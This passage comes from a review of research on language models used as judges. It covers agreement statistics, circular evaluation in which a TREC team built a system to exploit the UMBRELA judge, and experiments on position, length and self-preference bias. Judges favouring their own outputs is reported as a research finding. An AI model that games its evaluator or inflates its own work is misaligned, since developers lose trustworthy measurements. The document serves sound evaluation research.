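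Random labels could pass a check that compares only the distribution of labels. About 69% of the sentences in the dataset are harmful, 8% are attempts to preserve safety and 23% are neutral. A program that assigned these labels at random, at those rates, would reproduce the distribution almost perfectly, but it would match the correct labels on only 53% of sentences, by chance, and its kappa would be 0. A perfect annotator could also fail the check, because the 691 sentences come from only 13 pieces of reasoning and may not be typical of the rest.

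Claude's labels may well be good, since it had detailed definitions, examples and the full context. The researchers could test this directly with little effort by having Claude label the human-annotated sentences it hadn't seen as examples, then calculating kappa between its labels and the human ones.

The gap matters because models are scored against Claude's labels. A small Llama model trained on those labels reached an F1 of 0.64 on the 16 categories, while the best general-purpose model reached 0.56. Some of that lead may come from learning Claude's labeling habits.

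### Agreement on items and agreement on rankings

A developer may only need a judge to rank systems correctly, even if it misgrades some answers. A system's score is an average over many answers, so random errors largely cancel out. For example, text-davinci-003 agreed poorly with the teachers on single stories but still rated the right group higher.

Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, tested this with hate speech. Three small open models labelled posts from one Spanish and two English datasets, with no definition of hate speech in the prompt. The researchers then ranked a series of classifiers using the models' labels and, separately, the human labels. Each cell gives the model's kappa with the human majority label, then the tau between the two rankings.

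| | DETESTS (Spanish) | HateXplain | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | 0.31 / 0.95 | 0.34 / 0.96 | 0.30 / 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 / 0.93 | 0.03 / 0.85 | 0.02 / 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.04 / 0.89 | 0.01 / 0.42 | −0.02 / −0.75 |

The human annotators' average kappa with one another was between 0.50 and 0.78, and none of the models came close to that level of agreement on individual posts. Yet Nemo reproduced the ranking almost perfectly on all three datasets. Llama did nearly as well on the Spanish posts despite a kappa of just 0.05, while DeepSeek largely reversed the ranking on one dataset.

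The way Piot and colleagues made the classifiers explains most of this. They weren't real programs. The researchers took the human labels and flipped a random share of them, with a larger share for each worse classifier. Suppose a judge matches the human labels on a share *a* of posts, and a classifier has a share *p* of its labels flipped. The judge will find the classifier correct on

*a* × (1 − *p*) + (1 − *a*) × *p* = *a* − (2*a* − 1) × *p*

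of posts. With *a* = 0.6, a classifier with 10% errors scores 58% and one with 20% errors scores 56%. The scores are far too low, but the order is right, and it stays right on average for any judge that beats a coin flip. (The study used F1 instead of accuracy, which changes the details.)

Real systems' errors aren't random, and some may overlap with the judge's. Suppose a judge mislabels 150 of 1,000 posts. System A makes 100 errors, all on posts that the judge also gets wrong, and system B makes 80 errors, all on other posts. B is more accurate, at 92% to A's 90%. But if the labels are yes-or-no and the systems are scored against the judge's labels, A gets 95% because it differs from the judge only on the judge's other 50 errors. B gets 77% because it differs on 230 posts, the judge's 150 errors and its own 80.

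A high tau on artificial classifiers is therefore weak evidence that a judge will rank real ones correctly. Piot and colleagues advise checking the correlation on the dataset in question. Absolute scores need a separate check, because the F1 scores calculated from Llama's labels were off by about 0.35 on average, which would make those scores useless for deciding whether a filter is good enough to deploy.

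### Borderline answers about human rights

An answer on an expert subject can sound reasonable and still break a rule that specialists know. For *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026), two researchers with backgrounds in human rights, political science and ethics wrote 1,124 questions about the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They labelled the answers of four chatbots as aligned with the Declaration, partially aligned or misaligned. One question asked whether a state should accept a death-row prisoner's offer to take part in medical experiments. ChatGPT said yes, citing respect for the prisoner's autonomy. The researchers marked this answer misaligned because, under international law, consent doesn't justify such experiments.

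The best judge, GPT-4o-mini with four examples in its prompt, reached an F1 of 89.8% (averaged over the two labels, weighted by how common each was) and a kappa of 0.77, calculated from its confusion matrix. The two researchers agreed with each other on 81.9% of a sample of 270 answers. This figure can't be compared directly with the judge's scores because the researchers' sample included partially aligned answers, which they found hard to separate from misaligned ones. Raad and colleagues left that category out of the judges' main test.

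Verdicts on 711 borderline answers depended heavily on the judge when the only options were "aligned" and "misaligned". With the same detailed instructions, GPT-4o-mini called 62% of the answers misaligned, Gemini 2.5 Flash 55%, Grok 4.1 Fast 47% and the Qatari model Fanar 9%. Adding examples narrowed the range but left the judges in the same order of strictness.

How a judge treats borderline answers can change a chatbot's result considerably. The experts rated 27% of Fanar's own answers partially aligned. If GPT-4o-mini and the Fanar judge treated those answers like the other borderline ones, Fanar's misalignment rate would be about 14 percentage points higher with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A benchmark that reports agreement only on clear cases does not reveal this difference.

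### Search results and circular evaluation

Researchers have long scored search engines with human relevance labels, which makes search a direct test of whether a judge can rank real systems. At TREC, a long-running evaluation programme, teams submit ranked lists of passages for a set of queries, and assessors grade each passage's relevance. The usual measure, NDCG, is higher when the most relevant passages are near the top, and equals 1 for a perfect ranking.

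In 2024, Upadhyay and colleagues compared human relevance grades with those from UMBRELA, a tool that uses a language model to grade passages. They ranked 75 systems by each set of grades, found a tau of 0.89 between the two rankings, and concluded that UMBRELA could replace fully manual grading. Clarke and Dietz disagreed in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (2024). They noted that earlier researchers had found a tau of 0.86 with text-davinci-003 and had still warned against dropping human assessors.

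One objection is that bad systems inflate the overall agreement figure, since any judge can tell them from good ones. Among the top 20 systems, tau was only 0.51, which means people and UMBRELA disagreed about which system was better in 24% of pairs. Researchers need comparisons among top systems to prove that a new method beats the best existing one.

Some of that disagreement may be noise. People had graded passages for only 27 queries, and the best systems had similar scores, so a second team of assessors might also have ordered those systems differently. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge this, but argue that the burden of proof lies with those who want to replace human assessors.

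Their stronger objection is circularity. Grading passages by relevance and sorting them by relevance are the same task, so a team can build the judge into its search engine. If the judge grades passage X above passage Y, but people would grade Y above X, a system that sorts by the judge's grades puts X first. That order is perfect according to the judge's grades, even though it is a mistake according to the human ones.

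A team at the University of Waterloo, where Clarke works, entered a system designed to exploit this. It pooled the top results of 15 simpler searches and had GPT-4o grade and compare the passages using a different prompt from UMBRELA's. The system came fifth in UMBRELA's ranking and 28th in the human one.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team did something similar. They re-sorted each system's results by UMBRELA's grades and scored them again.

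| Systems compared | Tau with human ranking, original results | Tau after sorting by UMBRELA's grades |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | about 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on UMBRELA's judgments but only 0.68 to 0.72 on human judgments. These inflated scores are better evidence of disagreement than the negative tau for the top five systems. Five systems form only ten pairs, and although UMBRELA reversed seven of them, the systems' human scores were very close.

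The simulation is an extreme case because it used the same grades for sorting and scoring. Using a judge inside a system can be legitimate, since sorting by UMBRELA's grades also consistently improved the systems' scores from human raters. In a separate entry, the Waterloo team sorted a standard system's results with a language model, which moved the system from ninth to fourth place in the human ranking. A higher score from the judge can therefore reflect a real improvement, a mistake the system shares with the judge, or both, and the judge's scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

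Clarke and Dietz also argue that only people can supply a gold standard, since search engines exist to serve people. The case against circular evaluation doesn't depend on that claim, because a system that could consult the human assessors' grades while sorting its results would also get an inflated score. Teams at TREC can't do this because they don't have the grades when they submit, but anyone can run a public judge, or a close imitation of it, as often as they like.

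The same thing can happen to a chatbot when its developer uses a judge's scores to pick training examples or prompts and then reports that judge's score as the result. Using a different judge only partly solves this, because models often make the same mistakes. A sample of human grades can correct the result, but people have to grade answers from each system being compared, because the judge's error may be much larger on a system tuned to its scores than on the others.

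## Experiments on bias and inconsistency in model judges

A judge can agree with people for the wrong reason. If people usually prefer the longer answer because it covers more, a judge that rewards only length will often agree with them. To find such problems, researchers change one feature that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two answers, and see whether the verdict changes. They don't need human labels for this, because if a judge picks answer X when X comes first and answer Y when Y comes first, the two verdicts can't both be right.

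### A judge that always picks the first answer

Suppose a judge compares answers from chatbots X and Y to 100 questions and always picks the answer it sees first. With X's answers first, X wins all 100 comparisons. Four more runs give the same result, so the judge looks perfectly reliable. But when the researcher swaps the order of the answers, Y wins all 100.

Researchers measure the effect of answer order in two ways. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which swapping the answers changes the verdict. Position bias is how far the share of wins for the answer shown first is from one half when the judge sees every pair in both orders. A judge that always picks the answer in the same position has a flip rate of 100% and a position bias of 0.5, the maximum. A judge can also flip often and have no position bias. If swapping changes 40 verdicts, 20 because the judge picked the first answer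 both times and 20 because it picked the second both times, the two effects cancel out.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models and found judges like the imaginary one, though less extreme. On MT-Bench, the set of open-ended questions from the previous section, Qwen 3 8B had both the highest test–retest reliability of any judge, 0.992, and the highest position bias, 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. Only these two of 16 judges had a reliability above 0.95 and a bias above 0.10, so the combination isn't typical, but repeating the test with the answers in the same order would never have revealed the bias.

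The bias figures may reflect more than the order of the answers. Without ties, position bias can't exceed half the flip rate. Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict on 7.7% of pairs, so its bias should be at most about 0.04, but the reported figure is 0.057. Ties may have counted against the first answer, or the two tests may have used different pairs. Norman and colleagues also turned off written reasoning in models that normally reason before answering, so the results may not describe how those models behave in ordinary use.

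### Order of the answers

Three early studies found large order effects. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice and asked judges to compare the answers. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared answers from different chatbots to 80 questions. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) compared summaries of news articles. The table shows how often swapping the order changed the verdict.

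| Study | What the judge compared | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Two GPT-3.5 answers | 35% | 51% |
| Wang and colleagues | Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT | 46% | 83% |
| Wang and colleagues | Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-13B | 5% | 53% |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Summaries by models and people | 25% | 58% |

With GPT-3.5 as the judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 2.5% of questions when Vicuna's answer came first and on 82.5% when it came second, even though the prompt instructed the judge not to let order affect its decision. GPT-4 favored the first answer, but its verdicts were fairly stable when it scored the answers at least three points apart on a ten-point scale. Order therefore matters most in close comparisons. The test by Zheng and colleagues was especially hard because even people sometimes couldn't tell the two answers apart.

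Some apparent position bias can come from the labels on the answers. In a test by Zheng and colleagues, Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of pairs. When they renamed the two assistants, that share fell to 11%, and the model favoured the second answer more often than the first.

Newer judges usually do better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports a flip rate of 32% for the tiny Qwen3-1.7B and 12% to 15% for recent MiniMax models. Norman and colleagues found a position bias of only 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6.

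A judge that shows little bias on one task may show more on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias of 0.041 on MT-Bench. But *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that order affected the model's verdict in 908 comparisons on SummEval, a set of news summaries. The model chose the summary shown second in both orders in 794 of these comparisons, and the one shown first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such comparisons and a much weaker lean towards the second summary. Harder questions can also make a judge less stable. Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's flip rate rose from 13% on MT-Bench to 38% on JudgeBench, whose answers are objectively right or wrong.

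### Length

A longer answer may deserve to win if it contains more useful information, so a fair test of length bias has to add words without adding content. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list, and put the reworded copy in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 both preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time.

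Norman and colleagues suggest that length is now much less of a concern. For all 21 models, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. But they measured this on existing answers, which differed in quality as well as length. If the longer answers in a collection are slightly worse, a judge biased toward padding could still show no correlation.

Some judges still favour longer answers when experimenters add the padding themselves. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested four judges on answers that were expanded without being improved and on answers that were truncated so that they were incomplete. Three judges, one of them a Llama model, favoured the expanded answers, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44, where 0 means no preference. Claude slightly preferred the shorter originals, at −0.12. All four usually rated complete answers above truncated ones, so the three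 that favoured padding weren't judging by length alone. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, stock harmless filler produced a bias score of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

### Answers from the judge's own family

Self-preference is harder to test, because a judge that often picks its own answers may have written the best ones. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers won 10% more often when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were. Claude-v1's won 25% more often under Claude-v1, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They considered the data too limited to determine whether models are biased towards their own answers.

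Panickssery and colleagues detected self-preference bias without human ratings. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with an average confidence of 0.7, while GPT-3.5 prefers its own with an average confidence of 0.5. If the two judges agreed about quality, the two confidences would add up to 1. They add up to 1.2, so at least one judge overrates its own summaries. In the study, the sum was above 1 for every pair of models.

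The researchers then asked whether models favour their own writing because they recognize it. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, self-preference increased as recognition improved. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove causation. They also swapped the authorship labels on the summaries. On one of two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred the summary wrongly labelled as their own, but the swap made no clear difference on the other dataset.

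*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) separates the effect of authorship labels from that of writing style. Ten models chose sets of story constraints from a shared list, then judged one another's choices. Because every model chose from the same list, the sets had no writing style. Without labels, self-preference disappeared and even reversed slightly. With labels, judges raised the scores of sets marked as their own and lowered those of sets marked as another model's, regardless of which model had chosen them. Hiding the author's name is therefore worthwhile, but it may not be enough for ordinary text, which does have a writing style.

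*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports self-preference for medical answers even when the judges didn't know who had written them. The study compares the rank an answer gets from the judge that wrote it with the rank the same answer gets from outside judges. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. This was true even of Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, so counting how often Qwen picked itself would have missed the bias.

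Other recent studies found little or no effect:

- *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had large models judge feedback from smaller ones. Compared with other judges, Gemma favoured its own family by 3.8 percentage points and Llama by 2.6, while Qwen marked its family down by 2.8.
- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted human scores to remove real differences in quality. The remaining family preferences were between −0.035 and +0.028 standard deviations, and none was statistically significant.
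- On *SecRespond*, the cybersecurity benchmark by Wang and colleagues, none of the three judges gave noticeably higher scores to its own family. The judges differed mainly in strictness, with GPT-5.4 Pro giving the lowest scores.

These three studies tested preference for a model family, whereas the medical study tested each judge on its own answers, which may explain some of the difference. A bias of two or three points hardly matters when one system is far ahead, but it could decide a close comparison. Multimodal judges may be more prone to this bias. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), every model that judged text about images favoured its own output, though GPT-4o did so relatively little.

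### Repeated runs and different judges

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same pairs of answers to 29 questions, with each judge repeating every comparison 50 times at a temperature of 1. On average, a judge gave its most common verdict on a question in 86% of runs. The two judges' most common verdicts matched on 22 of the 29 questions (76%, kappa = 0.51).

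The 86% and 76% aren't directly comparable, because the first compares single runs with a majority and the second compares two majorities. On the 14 most stable questions, 2.9% of runs went against the majority, and on the other 15 it was 23.6%. If each question had only two possible verdicts, two single runs of the same judge would therefore agree on roughly

(14 × 94% + 15 × 64%) ÷ 29 = 79%

of the questions. Two majorities of 50 runs from the same judge would agree far more often than that. Most of the 24% disagreement between the judges therefore reflects a real difference between them, which more runs would not remove. With only 29 questions, though, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 88%.

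The test was deliberately difficult. When the judges scored the answers separately, the scores differed by less than 0.4 points out of 10 on average, but when the judges had to compare the answers, they usually named a winner. Lowering the temperature to 0 cut the share of minority verdicts from 13% to 3% for GPT-4o-mini and from 14% to 8% for GPT-4.1-mini, though GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts still split evenly on one question.

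Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 72% of questions. This is weak evidence of position bias, because GPT-4o-mini had written all the first answers itself and GPT-4o had written the others. The judge may have preferred its own writing, as Yagubyan acknowledges.

Since judges disagree, replacing one can change a benchmark's results even if the chatbots' answers stay the same. Yang and colleagues tested two kinds of judge upgrade, larger Qwen3 models and newer MiniMax releases, on four datasets. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, moving from Qwen3-1.7B to the 4B model raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. No step from one MiniMax release to the next made a reliable difference. On PandaLM, a set of more ordinary comparisons, the 32B Qwen3 model was no better than the 1.7B one (77% and 78%). A different judge came first on each of the three sets of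 paired answers. A developer who changes judges therefore needs to re-grade old systems' answers before comparing those systems with new ones.

### When the judge sees a decision

Some judges check another system's decision instead of comparing two answers. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) studied judges of systems that decide whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing. In one pair, both entries had the name "The Fast and the Furious" and the same director, but one was the 2001 film and the other was the whole series. The system correctly answered "non-match", but the judge gave this answer only 3 out of 10.

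The researchers define anchor bias as a judge's tendency to justify the decision it sees instead of weighing the evidence. To measure it, they reversed only the displayed decision. With detailed instructions, this moved the score by more than two points in 53% to 99% of pairs, depending on the judge and the data. The effect was largest for Claude Opus 4.7.

Unlike the order of two answers, the decision ought to affect the score. A perfect judge might give 10 to a correct decision and 0 to its reverse, so its score would change on every pair. Claude Opus 4.7's strong sensitivity to the decision may therefore be a sign of good judgement. Ravideshik and Kejriwal make the same point and conclude only that scores depend heavily on the displayed decision. The direction of the changes was mixed. The clearest sign that judges followed the label came from one system on a pair of databases with nearly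 identical names, where 70% to 80% of scores moved towards the new label under minimal instructions.

The scores separated right decisions from wrong ones poorly, which is better evidence of a problem. When judges saw the decision, the chance that a correct decision would score higher than an incorrect one ranged from 0.12 to 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing. When the models predicted the match themselves, they separated true matches from non-matches with scores of 0.93 to 1.00 on several datasets. That is a different task, so the improvement can't be credited entirely to hiding the label.

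### What averaging can and can't remove

Most remedies average several verdicts, but each kind of averaging removes different errors.

| Source of error | Repeating the same prompt | Using both orders | Using different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation between runs | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Preference for first or second place | Stays | Cancels on average | Cancels only if the models lean opposite ways |
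| Preference for padding | Stays | Stays | Stays if the models share it |
| Preference for one's own family | Stays | Stays | Shrinks if other families outnumber it |
| A misunderstanding that all the models share | Stays | Stays | Stays |

Wang and colleagues tested whether showing a model the answers in both orders made its judgments more accurate, using the majority view of three researchers on 80 questions as the standard. GPT-4 was 60.9% accurate with six runs in a single order and 62.5% accurate with three runs in each order, a gain of about one question at the same cost. The same change raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 55.6% to 58.7%. Most of GPT-4's improvement over its original accuracy of 52.7% came from having it explain its reasons before scoring and from repeating the runs.

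Sending the least stable 20% of questions to people raised GPT-4's accuracy to 73.8%, slightly above the individual researchers' average of 71.7%. But the answer key was the researchers' majority view, so the questions sent to people automatically counted as correct.

Using both orders also weakens real differences. Suppose chatbot X deserves to win 70% of comparisons, but the judge decides 40% of pairs by position alone. Averaged over both orders, X wins

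0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%

of the time. X is still ahead, but its lead over Y has shrunk from 40 points to 24. *OSCAR* (2026) finds this effect in real data. After averaging over both orders, Llama-4-Scout's estimated sensitivity to quality was only 54% of the value from a model that accounted for position. For gemma-3n-E4B it was 71%. Calling a tie whenever the two orders disagree, as Zheng and colleagues did, has a similar cost. The imaginary judge that always picks the first answer would return 100 ties.

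### Panels of different models

A panel helps less when its members make the same mistakes. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. About half of these shared mistakes were false reports of a contradiction.

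In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten model judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and varying the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove their shared errors. A researcher who treats ten judges' votes on 100 pairs as 1,000 independent votes will therefore report too narrow a margin of error. With errors this correlated, the margin should be about 1.7 times as wide.

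Repeating a single model is usually worse than using a jury of different models. Yang and colleagues found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated Qwen3 runs on LLMBar, so five votes gave little more information than one. Going from one vote to five raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

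### Rubrics and reference answers

Rubrics don't reliably prevent self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research by Pombal and colleagues that found same-family preference in rubric-based grading, and *The Judge Is Not Impartial* concludes that rubric design doesn't control self-preference effectively. The *SecRespond* result was more encouraging, perhaps because its checkpoints covered specific facts. Rubrics can also introduce order effects, since a prompt must list the possible scores in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests for this by rearranging the list so that each score appears equally often in every position.

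Reference answers help most when the judge might accept a wrong answer. As the previous section described, giving GPT-4 a worked solution sharply reduced its errors in grading maths. It had misgraded some problems it could solve itself because the wrong answers misled it. A reference lets the judge check answers against a solution, though an error in the reference can also mislead it. References are less dependable against self-preference. In the study of multimodal judges, adding references usually changed the size of the bias, but the judges still favoured their own output.
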